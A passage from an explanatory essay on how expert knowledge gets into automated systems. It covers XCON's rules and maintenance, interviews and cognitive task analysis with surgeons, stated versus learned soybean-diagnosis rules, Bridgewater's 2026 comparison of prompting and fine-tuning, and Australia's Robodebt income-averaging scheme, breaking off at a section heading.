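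Programmers can often deal with an exception by adding a narrower rule. If two of XCON's rules matched and one had all the other's conditions plus more, the program used the more specific one, so programmers could leave the general rule unchanged. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, cites an experiment in which a researcher encoded an oil company's procedure manual and found that rules with exceptions were the most natural way to do it. This method works well for exceptions that somebody has already noticed.

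### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and pioneer of expert systems, argued that the main obstacle to building them was getting knowledge out of experts and into a program, a problem that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. By the late 1980s, it had led "an army of research workers" to look for better ways to interview experts, according to *The problem of knowledge elicitation*, an editorial in a journal for knowledge engineers. The editorial said it was unclear whether industry was using their results. Some researchers avoided the interview by having a program learn rules from solved cases, as in 1980 work on soybean diseases.

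XCON was a favourable case for elicitation because Dick Caruso, an engineer at Digital, had already done much of the codification. He had divided the job into smaller tasks and described the actions in each. He also gave McDermott two detailed manuals. With these and some phone calls, McDermott wrote 250 rules in about three months of work, enough for simple orders.

McDermott guessed that he had about half the necessary knowledge. Five months later the program had about 750 rules, and he was surprised to find that special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The script had supplied roughly the first third of the knowledge XCON needed to pass its first formal test, and most of the rest came from the experts' reactions to XCON's mistakes.

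Those reactions usually led to several new rules per mistake, because the mistake reminded the expert of related situations that nobody had mentioned. McDermott concluded that experts could apparently supply the missing knowledge only when the program's mistakes showed them what it lacked. For two parts of the job, he wrote fixed routines because the experts swore they had told him everything, but they had not.

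### Fifty test orders

In late 1979, Digital tested XCON on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts examined the layouts, spending about an hour on most of them, and found 12 mistakes. Ten of these were in details that the technical editors didn't normally work out at all. The experts thought XCON would probably do better than people, whose attention sometimes lapsed. Digital put it into regular use in January 1980 and expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon.

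From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong data about a part, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a mistake in entering the order, and confusion by the person who filed the report. If each report had one cause, wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders, and wrong data about parts affected another 8%.

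Together, the program's own faults affected about 24% of orders. The test had found 12 mistakes in 50 orders, which is also 24% if each was in a different order. The developers had corrected all 12, yet the rate had hardly changed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because orders had become more complicated and the developers had rewritten the program in the meantime. But they fit McDermott's explanation that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so there were always more faults to find.

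A test of 50 orders was too small to find most exceptions. An exception that occurs in 1% of orders has about a 60% chance of not appearing among 50 (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). With 300 orders the chance falls to about 5%, but checking them at an hour each would have taken more than seven working weeks.

A larger test would probably not have revealed the missing parts. If the 50 orders were typical, about ten were incomplete, so the experts had plenty of chances to notice. But they were judging whether each layout was correct, and the layouts were correct. The fault became visible only when someone tried to build from them.

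### The people who kept XCON working

XCON improved a great deal. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. These figures are second-hand, from a teaching page that doesn't define accuracy. Even if XCON got 98% of orders right, it would have made mistakes in 1,600 of the 80,000.

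The number of rules also grew. The first four figures below come from McDermott. The next two come from a 1984 account by Judith Bachant and McDermott, as reported in KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, and the last from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 |
| September 1979 | about 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 |
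| December 1980 | about 850 |
| 1982 | about 2,000 |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

This growth is a poor measure of what the first experts left out. The rewrite added some abilities but had a third fewer rules, mostly because the old version contained needless and overlapping rules. Of the roughly 350 rules added in the second half of 1980, only about 100 filled gaps that problem reports had revealed. The rest let XCON do new work, such as arranging cabinets in a customer's room. Until then it had assumed an endlessly long room with everything in a straight line, so it couldn't work out the exact length of some cables. McDermott knew about that gap and had put off dealing with it, so it was much less dangerous than the gap over missing parts.

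Much of the later work was keeping up with new products. Soloway and colleagues found that about half the rules changed every year, which in 1987 meant roughly 3,100 rules, or 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new programming language. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of the program's product knowledge changed each year. No one person could understand all of it, so Digital divided the rules into modules and its maintainers specialised.

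Wright and colleagues built a similar program for telephone equipment at AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast. They found that engineers couldn't work out every rule from the equipment itself, because the marketing department didn't allow some combinations of parts that would have worked. A maintainer who doesn't know where such a rule came from can't tell when it has stopped applying.

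Digital planned a team of 12 to look after XCON and had filled every post by December 1980. The team had a manager, five people who worked on the rules, three who collected data about parts, and three who improved the flow of information between XCON and the departments that used it. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, Polit says the team needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital later trained its maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

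Digital also kept people who could recognise a bad layout. The technical editor who had handled the VAX-11/780, the first computer XCON covered, became XCON's supervisor and checked its diagrams before they reached the technicians. According to KubeDojo, other former technical editors became reviewers and mentors. British Gas, by contrast, had paid many of its most experienced clerks to leave before its new software arrived. Bainbridge's warning still applies to Digital, since an editor who only checks layouts gets less practice at producing them. But the editors saw XCON's work every day and had a form for reporting problems. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a 1989 paper by members of Digital's team, reviews a decade of such systems.

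The drug company Eli Lilly had a similar arrangement that depended largely on one man. Gaines quotes the company's account of an expert system that monitored fermentation tanks and was nicknamed "Phil in a box" after the specialist whose reasoning it copied. Within a few weeks, Phil was satisfied that it reached the same conclusions he would have from the data, and it saved him 40 hours a month. When it detected a problem or its conclusion was uncertain, it paged him or an assistant. In 1993 Phil took early retirement, as did many of the plant's other experienced staff. The rules preserved his routine judgements but couldn't settle the cases he used to be paged about. The account presents the system as a success and describes no accident after he left.

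### Forsythe among the knowledge engineers

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe suspected that interviewers, as well as experts, left out knowledge. She observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories. When they described their own work, they systematically left parts out, particularly meetings and other dealings with colleagues. Forsythe thought they made similar omissions when they collected knowledge from experts.

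Roy summarises her account of how this happened. The engineers thought it was fairly obvious what knowledge was and assumed that all the useful parts were in the expert's head. So they relied on interviews, which reveal only what experts are aware of knowing. An anthropologist would also watch experts at work and compare what they did with what they said. Most systems also drew on a single expert, so one person's habits were treated as those of the whole field.

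In an early description of brittleness, engineers said that an expert system "fell off the knowledge cliff" when a case lay just outside its rules. A person at the edge of her knowledge usually gets slower and less certain, but an expert system could go straight from a good answer to an absurd one. The engineers saw this as a technical problem, but Forsythe argued that it came partly from their own unstated assumptions, because they took some knowledge so much for granted that they never wrote it down.

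XCON supports part of Forsythe's argument. If the developers had spent a few days watching the factory deal with incomplete orders, they would probably have seen that their rule was unsuitable. But McDermott doesn't fit her description of engineers who overlook the social side of their work. He wrote that most of the effort went into helping people at Digital understand the program and the new attitude to programming it required. Forsythe's link between the engineers' assumptions and the knowledge cliff is plausible, but she didn't compare systems built from interviews with systems built from observation, so her fieldwork can't show how much difference the method makes.

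James Fleck responded to Forsythe's work in *Knowing Engineers?*, and she replied in *STS (Re)constructs Anthropology*. Roy, writing as a student, accepts that the omissions were real but blames the rule format more than the engineers' outlook. He argues that people who can store knowledge only as formal rules will come to think of it that way. He adds that AI researchers outside expert systems had already recognised that any way of representing knowledge leaves things out.

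The two explanations lead to different remedies. If Forsythe is right, engineers should spend more time watching people work, but if Roy is right, that won't help much until the program can hold knowledge that doesn't fit into a rule. Roy goes too far in saying that any system built by extracting experts' knowledge is "doomed to failure". XCON was built that way, and it configured tens of thousands of orders. It did a narrow job in which most constraints were physical facts about parts, and its owner could afford to keep repairing it.

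### How much surgeons leave out

The best measurements of what experts omit come from studies of surgeons, because researchers can compare a surgeon's description of an operation with a fuller list of its steps. Years of practice make much of a surgeon's knowledge automatic, so she no longer notices that she is using it.

Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed the same experts using cognitive task analysis, a more structured method, to find out how much the experts had left out while teaching and how much of it the interviews could recover.

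A surgeon's actions, such as making a cut, are different from the decisions about whether, when or how to do them. For example, the surgeon may have to decide whether a patient's anatomy calls for a different cut. A script made only of actions may be good enough for a routine operation, but a learner needs the decisions too when a patient is unusual.

Yeung, McMillan and colleagues measured how many steps surgeons leave out when they describe a skill. They had three surgeons describe each of several basic skills and identified 12 to 29 steps per skill. Depending on the skill, the average surgeon left out 27–40% of the steps, and only 30–48% appeared in all three surgeons' accounts.

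Experts appear to omit even more of the decisions. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, which summarises earlier research, reports that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70% of the analytical and critical decisions a task requires. The gap between the two figures is only a rough guide, since they come from studies of different procedures. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) also note, in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, that experts in many fields often omit critical information about their judgements and decisions.

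These percentages depend on what the researchers count as the complete list of steps. They usually build it from several experts' accounts, so a step that every expert forgets won't count as missing, and the true omission rate could be higher. The percentages could also exaggerate how much a surgeon forgot, because surgeons sometimes do the same operation in different ways, and one who doesn't mention a step may not use it.

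Interviewing more experts should help most when their omissions differ. If three experts each independently leave out a third of the actions, all three will miss about 4% of them (⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓). If they each leave out 70% of the decisions, again independently, all three will miss about 34%. The real figure for decisions is probably higher, since experts with similar training are likely to take the same things for granted. Forsythe found that systems were usually built from one expert, so they had no other expert's account to fill in what that person left out.

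### Recovering what experts leave out

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what people notice, know and decide while they work. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists several of them. A researcher may watch the expert work, ask her to think aloud during the task, stop a recording to ask why she did something, or have her go back over a particular difficult incident. All these methods give the expert something specific to react to, much as XCON's faulty layouts did for Digital's experts.

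The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (2026) recommends asking experts directly about problems. The interviewer takes them through a procedure one step at a time and asks what good and bad performance look like, which errors they have made or seen, and why patients sometimes need a second operation. These questions are far more likely to bring up exceptions than "How do you do this?"

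*Dissecting cardiac surgery* shows what such interviews can produce. Its researchers showed nine experts video clips of heart bypass surgery and asked about the thinking behind each stage. They identified 137 items: 43 pitfalls, 38 strategies, 33 decision points and 23 critical communications between team members. The communications exist only between people, and Forsythe thought engineers overlooked knowledge of that kind.

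Cognitive task analysis recovers only some of what experts omit. The neonatal article reports that surgeons prompted in this way described 22% more steps on average than when they taught without prompts. An expert who left out half the steps would still leave out a large share after a gain of that size.

The extra detail seems to help learners. The same article cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, in which people taught from cognitive task analysis outperformed others by 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average learner taught this way did better than about 81% of the others. But this is evidence about teaching people, who can fill in missing details that an expert system can't.

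The method is also slow. The surgical framework suggests allowing three to six months and typically using more than 15 experts. That is reasonable for an operation that changes little for years. But at Digital, about half the rules changed every year, so roughly a quarter of the results could have been out of date by the end of a six-month analysis.

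## Stated rules against learned examples: soybeans in 1980, financial news in 2026

An organisation that has records of its experts' decisions can have a program learn from those records instead of interviewing the experts. Two experiments, 46 years apart, compared this approach with using rules the experts stated. The first was about soybean diseases, and the second, at the hedge fund Bridgewater, was about financial documents. Learning from decisions gave more accurate results both times, although the experts' written rules already covered most of what the task needed.

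### Two sets of rules for the same diseases

In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), Michalski and Chilausky wanted an alternative to interviewing experts. They worked on a program to diagnose soybean diseases for farmers. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes a later version that covered 17 diseases common in the state.

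The developers of that version chose 41 facts to record about each plant and its surroundings, such as the month, the rainfall and any spots on the leaves. They picked facts that a farmer could check in the field without a microscope. Both sets of rules used facts of this kind, so someone had specified what to look at before either method began.

For the first set, the researchers wrote down how plant pathologists said they made a diagnosis. The pathologists considered some symptoms crucial and others merely supportive, so a rule could have main conditions and confirming conditions:

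score = 0.8 × (average of the main conditions) + 0.2 × (average of the confirming conditions)

A condition normally counts as 1 if the plant meets it and 0 if it doesn't, but a rule can give partial credit. If a disease is most likely in August, for example, August might count as 1, July as 0.8 and June as 0.6. Some conditions apply only at certain times. A plant with downy mildew should have mouldy seeds in September or October, but in other months the rule ignores the seeds.

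The second set of rules did not require anyone to explain how to make a diagnosis. A program received a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed and searched for combinations of facts that fitted each disease. Either of two combinations satisfies its rule for purple seed stain, and the shorter one is normal leaves with abnormal seeds of normal size. A pathologist describing the disease would almost certainly mention the colour purple, but the program only had to distinguish the disease from the others in its examples. A person can still read this rule and object to it, which is much harder with a modern model trained on examples.

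### One plant with mildew

Michalski and colleagues worked through the stated rules for a plant seen in August. Rainfall and temperature are normal, and the damage covers whole fields. The leaves are abnormal, with mildew on their upper surface and spots without yellow halos, and some have fallen early. The stem is normal.

The rule for powdery mildew has three main conditions: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew grows on the upper leaf surface. The plant meets all three. It meets one of the two confirming conditions, because the temperature is at least normal but the rainfall isn't below normal.

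Downy mildew grows on the lower leaf surface, so the plant fails that main condition and meets the others. It has lost leaves early but has no malformed ones, so it meets one of the two confirming conditions.

| | Powdery mildew | Downy mildew |
|---|---|---|
| Main conditions met | 3 of 3 (1.00) | 6 of 7 (0.86) |
| Confirming conditions met | 1 of 2 (0.50) | 1 of 2 (0.50) |
| Score | 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.90 | 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.79 |

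(The printed rule for downy mildew actually has eight main conditions, which would give 0.80, but the order stays the same.)

The program rejected any disease that scored below 0.65 under the stated rules, then listed the best match, followed by any others within 0.2 of it. The farmer would therefore see powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative. If the farmer turned the leaf over and found the mildew on the lower surface instead, downy mildew would score 0.90 and powdery mildew 0.64, just below the cutoff, so the program would list only downy mildew.

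### Where the stated rules lost

Michalski and colleagues report how both sets of rules did on 340 cases:

| | Stated rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis listed, first or as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis given | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The stated rules failed to rank the right disease first in about 96 cases, but in about 85 of those it was further down the list. The pathologists had described each disease well enough for the program to recognise it, but often not well enough to rank it above similar ones.

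People who describe a disease tend to list its symptoms and may not think to mention what separates it from a disease they haven't been asked about, which would explain the poor ranking. But the researchers also assumed the weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so their formula may have contributed. A similar technical choice made formulas look worse than bank loan officers until Goldberg rescaled the data. The researchers also chose the cut-offs and the ways of combining conditions by experiment, which would make both sets of rules look better than they are if the experiments used the same 340 cases.

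The ranking matters more to a farmer who treats the crop for the first disease on the list than to an adviser who can examine the plant again and may need only the right three candidates.

### Edwards finds rules that contradict the cases

About ten years later, Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to reproduce some of the results with a public copy of the data. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992) includes her 1991 note and some of her letters. She found two stated rules that didn't fit the cases. The rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten test plants with the disease had grown in above-normal rainfall. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the stated rule required normal or higher rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or lower.

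She also couldn't reproduce the published results for the stated rules, even for a simple rule such as the one for brown stem rot. But her copy of the data differed from the data in the original experiment. It listed 144 plants as having stems that were normal but had fallen over, and 39 with a colour recorded for a canker they didn't have. She concluded that someone had probably swapped "yes" and "no" for fallen stems, because swapping them back removed all 144 contradictions and created only four new ones, in other plants.

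Michalski's group sent Edwards a second file, which wasn't the original data either. In that file, ten of the 17 plants with root rot had above-normal rainfall and only one had below-normal, so the stated rule still looked wrong. But the leaf-spot cases now fitted the pathologists' rule and contradicted the learned one. Edwards couldn't tell which was right.

Her failure to reproduce the results is therefore weak evidence against the experiment. The contradictions are more useful because they show how to check stated rules and recorded cases against each other. Comparing the root-rot rule with ten solved cases would have exposed the conflict in minutes. Conversely, a program that learns from swapped answers will learn the swap, while anyone who knows plants would question a record of a normal stem that has fallen over.

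### Bridgewater writes better instructions

Bridgewater wants to build an "artificial investor" that can do everything its human investors do, according to *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Bridgewater's researchers started with a much simpler job, sorting the documents that investors receive every day. They worked with Thinking Machines Lab, whose Tinker service lets customers fine-tune AI models. The results appeared on the lab's site in June.

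They tested the model on six tasks. In three, it had to decide whether a news article mattered to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signalled the direction of interest rates, or whether a research document helped answer an investor's question. The other three mostly involved finding where repeated standard text began or new analysis ended in documents and emails.

Investors found the tasks easy but had trouble explaining their decisions. They thought an article headed "Trump insists Greenland is his" was irrelevant to US markets, but one about shares falling after Trump threatened China with tariffs was relevant. Both are about geopolitics and finance, so a rule based on subject matter wouldn't separate them.

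The researchers first gave general-purpose models a prompt that did little more than name each task, then had Bridgewater's experts write fuller instructions. The table gives average accuracy across the six tasks, measured against the investors' answers.

| Model | Bare instructions | Expert-written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.1% | 74.3% |
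| GPT 5.4 | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 78.0% |

A model that Su and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled documents reached 84.7%, or about 15 mistakes per hundred answers. GPT 5.5 made about 52 mistakes per hundred with bare instructions and 22 with the experts' instructions. Better instructions therefore prevented roughly 30 mistakes, and the fine-tuned model prevented another six or seven. An organisation that went straight to training because its experts "can't explain what they do" would have missed the cheaper and larger improvement.

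Part of that improvement came from asking separately whether a story was relevant and whether it was interesting. A small company's first sale of shares is financial news, but it won't interest an investor who studies whole economies. The experts therefore suggested three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. The investors could explain this distinction, even though they couldn't fully explain their judgement. Automatic methods for improving the prompts added nothing further.

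However, the 30-point gain over the bare instructions is partly due to how vague they were. Almost any explanation of what Bridgewater meant by "relevant" would have helped.

### Sending disputed labels to the experts

To train their own model, Su and colleagues first bought labels from vendors whose staff weren't investment experts. Models trained on these did poorly, and the researchers found that many of the labels were wrong. Having investors check every document would have been expensive, so they looked for the labels most likely to need checking:

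1. They trained a model on all the non-experts' labels.
2. They asked the model to label the same documents again.
3. Where its answer differed from the original label, they sent the document to an investor, who decided.
4. They used the corrected labels to train the final model.

If a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, probably either the document is difficult or the label is wrong. The method therefore used the investors' time where it was likely to matter most, much like an escalation rule.

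Having investors review only the labels that differ from a model's predictions would work less well for mistakes that all the labellers make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labellers mislabel 100 of 1,000 articles. Forty are careless slips, and the other 60 are articles about small share sales, which they all wrongly label as interesting. The predictions of a model trained on these labels would probably differ from most of the 40 slips. But the model would also learn to label small share sales as interesting, so its predictions would match all 60 of those wrong labels and no investor would see them. Having investors also check a random sample of the matching labels would expose the shared mistake.

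Su and colleagues tested the final model on documents they had kept out of training. A shared mistake would have lowered its score if it was common enough, but a rare one could have gone unnoticed.

Good labels alone weren't enough either. A standard training method greatly improved the model but left it below 80%, the accuracy investors wanted before they would trust it in daily work. The researchers reached 84.7% only after changing the method, in part by alternating between batches from different tasks instead of mixing the tasks together.

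### How far to trust the comparison

The fine-tuned model was a version of Qwen3-235B, while the prompted models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The difference between 78.2% and 84.7% therefore reflects both the training and the change of model. A fairer test would compare the fine-tuned Qwen with the original Qwen given the experts' instructions. If the original did worse than GPT 5.5 on those instructions, which is likely, the labelled examples added more than 6.5 points.

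Two other experiments suggest that the choice of model isn't the main explanation. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) found that fine-tuning a small Llama model to score essays worked much better than only giving it instructions. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), an even smaller fine-tuned Llama scored 3.7 and 3.3 points higher on two classification tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, which had five solved examples in its prompt. The second comparison is useful because Su and colleagues don't report testing a prompt with a few examples, which is an easy option between instructions and training.

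The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the figures come from Bridgewater and Thinking Machines' own evaluation, and that both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Thinking Machines sells the kind of training that came out ahead. Bridgewater doesn't report how often two of its investors agree, so it's hard to know whether 84.7% is close to what a colleague would score.

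The newest model in the comparison dates from May 2026. More capable ones have appeared since, so some of the gap may have closed. Su and colleagues thought newer models were improving slowly at these tasks, but their evidence covers only a few months. Even a better general model would need instructions or examples to identify the stories Bridgewater's investors find interesting.

### Which journal would publish this?

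In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested the same models before and after fine-tuning, which avoids the problem of comparing different models. They reduced recent articles to short pitches that left out the methods, results, author names and journal. People and models then guessed which of four journal tiers had published each article. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

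Gong and colleagues found that fine-tuning on earlier pitches and their journals' tiers raised accuracy by an average of 35 percentage points across eight fields. In management research, they also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members. They gave 11 general-purpose models a written rubric that defined each tier by how novel and useful the idea was.

| Management pitches | Correct tier |
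|---|---|
| General-purpose models with the rubric, average | 31.1% |
| Editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote (excluding ties) | 41.6% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0–59.2% |

With the written rubric, the general models scored only six points above chance, far worse than with the instructions at Bridgewater. Much of the difficulty was deciding where one tier ended and the next began. Six of the 11 models never put a single pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of them in one tier. When Gong and colleagues instead showed models two pitches and asked which was better, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. GPT-5.2 scored 78.7% without fine-tuning.

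The general models could therefore rank ideas fairly well but not identify the field's boundaries between tiers. Similarly, the editors roughly agreed on which ideas were better but agreed on the exact tier little more often than chance. The stated soybean rules had the opposite weakness. They usually listed the right disease even when they didn't put it first, so most of their mistakes were in the order. A few solved examples would have helped the people writing the rules see what to fix in each case.

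The editors' score is a poor measure of how well they do their jobs, because an editor normally reads the whole article, and the journal's decision depended partly on methods and results that the pitch left out. A journal's tier is also only a rough proxy for the quality of an idea, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge. A model that learns to predict tiers could learn a field's prejudices along with its standards.

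### How much of a judgement fits into words

The results at Bridgewater and in management research might differ because they involve different kinds of judgement. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured this on 42 tasks, such as predicting which papers a conference accepts or which stories readers vote for. For each task, they compared a model that used only scores on written criteria with one that also learned directly from the texts.

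Their measure of accuracy, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so they calculated

share that fits into words = (AUC with written criteria − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For votes on short stories in one online forum, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria's share of the full model's gain was 0.165 ÷ 0.292, or about 57%. The share was at least 85% in journalism, law, coding and mathematics. In academic publishing, it was 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. It tended to be smaller when more people took part in each judgement. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but they don't claim to have proved that tacit knowledge causes the gap.

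On this evidence, written criteria should work better for sorting news than for judging research, which fits the two experiments. But even 61% is much better than one would expect from the rubric for management pitches. One likely reason is that programs derived Spangher and colleagues' criteria from texts with known outcomes, then fitted the weights to those outcomes. The management rubric had just two broad criteria and no fitted weights. Written criteria may be able to capture much more of a judgement than experts put into words when asked for their criteria.

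Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to recover those words from experts' behaviour. They showed GPT-4o how novice and expert tutors had replied to children's mistakes in mathematics, and had it write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. They gave these steps to people who had never tutored mathematics, and gave other novices three steps that an earlier team had developed from interviews with expert tutors. GPT-4o's steps brought novices' scores closer to the experts' than the interview steps did.

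GPT-4o also graded the replies, so it may have favoured advice in its own style, although Cho and colleagues had experienced tutors rate a sample as a check. The most successful version also let GPT-4o write any number of steps, while the interview guidance had only three. Still, the result suggests that an organisation can derive a written procedure from its experts' decisions, as Michalski's program did. Managers could read and correct that procedure before anyone used it.

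### Cases unlike the training cases

Neither the soybean experiment nor the Bridgewater test measured how a system handles an unfamiliar exception, because the test cases were of the same kinds as the training cases. According to Edwards, the public soybean files covered 19 diseases, but the published experiment used only 15, leaving out 36 test cases of the other four. Those cases could have been the most informative, because the right response to a disease that none of the rules cover is to give no diagnosis. The learned rules gave a diagnosis for every test case in the experiment, but that doesn't show whether they would withhold one when they should. The short rule for purple seed stain might accept any new disease that affected the seeds but not the leaves.

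Gong and colleagues did change the conditions, by shortening the management pitches to brief statements. Accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.2% for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and from 57.5% to 33.3% for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The small model had presumably relied on details of wording or framing in the familiar pitches that the short versions lacked.

Standards also change over time. A Qwen model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 got 46.7% of the recent management pitches right, compared with 58.3% for one trained on newer articles. The model trained on older articles labelled about 50% too many pitches "exceptional" because journals had become more selective. Models trained on management pitches also did much worse in the other seven fields, where GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9%. These changes of format, period and subject affect every case at once, so they differ from the single odd case that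 an experienced clerk would notice.

Gong and colleagues propose using the models' confidence to decide which pitches people should review. Across the eight fields, the models' most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6% of the time on average. That is promising for familiar cases, but the method also has to work on unfamiliar ones, where a brittle model could be confident and wrong.

Bridgewater still has investors who could recognise its model's mistakes. If Greenland began to move markets, they could correct a written instruction in minutes, whereas the fine-tuned model might need new labels and more training. But the worst mistakes are hard to see, because an investor will notice a dull article that gets through but not an important one that the model has filtered out. To find those, someone would have to read a random sample of the rejected documents.

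## Australia's Robodebt: automating one written step without the officers' checks

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's national government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. Its software estimated people's fortnightly income from a yearly figure. Compliance officers had sometimes made the same estimate, but only after checks that the government largely dropped. Many Australians got bills for money they didn't owe and couldn't prove that the bills were wrong. Such an error is easier to notice than an article wrongly discarded by Bridgewater's model.

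A later government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. It reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of how the scheme began, how it worked and why it lasted.

### What officers did about a mismatch

The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits through a programme called Centrelink. The law based a person's benefit on what she earned each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings fortnightly. Employers gave the tax office a total, often for the whole year. DHS compared the two sets of figures and found about 300,000 mismatches a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Richard Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments.

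A mismatch didn't prove that DHS had overpaid anyone. Officers ranked the mismatches by risk and reviewed about 20,000 of the most serious each year. For each one, an officer checked the person's file, then contacted them to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer used legal powers to get more detailed pay records from the employer. These reviews didn't always lead to a debt.

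According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), DHS policy in 2014 treated averaging as a last resort, for cases where neither the recipient nor anyone else could supply the fortnightly figures. Recipients often agreed that the average matched what they had actually earned. A former compliance officer in Queensland also told the Royal Commission that DHS had used averaging sparingly, The Canberra Times reports.

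### The automated sequence

In 2014, DHS staff proposed to deal with 866,857 mismatches left over from three financial years. At 20,000 a year, officers would have needed 43 years to review them. The government approved the plan in 2015 and expected it to recover about $1.1 billion before costs. In its automated form, it worked like this:

1. Software compared the tax office's figures with the earnings each person had reported.
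2. If they differed, DHS wrote to the person and told her to explain the difference online.
3. If she didn't reply, accepted the tax office's total or left gaps, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights in which her employer said she had worked.
4. If the average for a fortnight was more than she could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment.
5. DHS demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty. It could deduct the debt from her current benefit, take her tax refund or send debt collectors.

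From September 2016, DHS sent out 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases its officers used to review in a year. It planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, about 39 times the old yearly total.

The mix of cases also changed. Officers had already reviewed the riskiest mismatches from earlier years, and the Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably found most of the money owed. The remaining cases were therefore likely to include more people who owed little or nothing.

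### Two workers with the same yearly income

Suppose Anna earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. Ben earns $1,000 in all 26 fortnights, but claims benefit for the last 13 and reports no income. Both employers report $26,000 for the year. The software assigns each person $1,000 a fortnight, which is right for Ben but wrong for Anna.

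In 2010–11, a single adult on Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit, received about $470 a fortnight. She could earn $62 before losing any of it. She then lost 50 cents for each dollar she earned up to $250, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of $1,000 would therefore reduce her benefit by

0.5 × (250 − 62) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 250) = 94 + 450 = $544

This is more than the whole benefit, so the software would treat both as entitled to nothing. Each would get a debt of 13 × $470, or $6,110, which a 10% penalty would raise to $6,721. Ben was in fact overpaid by $6,110, but Anna owes nothing because she had no income while on benefit. This difference would be visible in their payslips but not in their yearly totals.

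Averaging could also make a debt too small. If someone on benefit all year earned $2,000 in a single fortnight and didn't report it, she would owe that fortnight's $470 benefit. Averaging would spread her earnings over the year, at about $77 a fortnight, and reduce her debt to about $194. Glenn confirms that averaging favoured some people. Overall, however, it increased debts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that DHS staff had calculated the increase at 13.06% in late 2014. When Glenn's office asked how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, DHS replied that it had done no such modelling.

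### A trial with officers still on the phone

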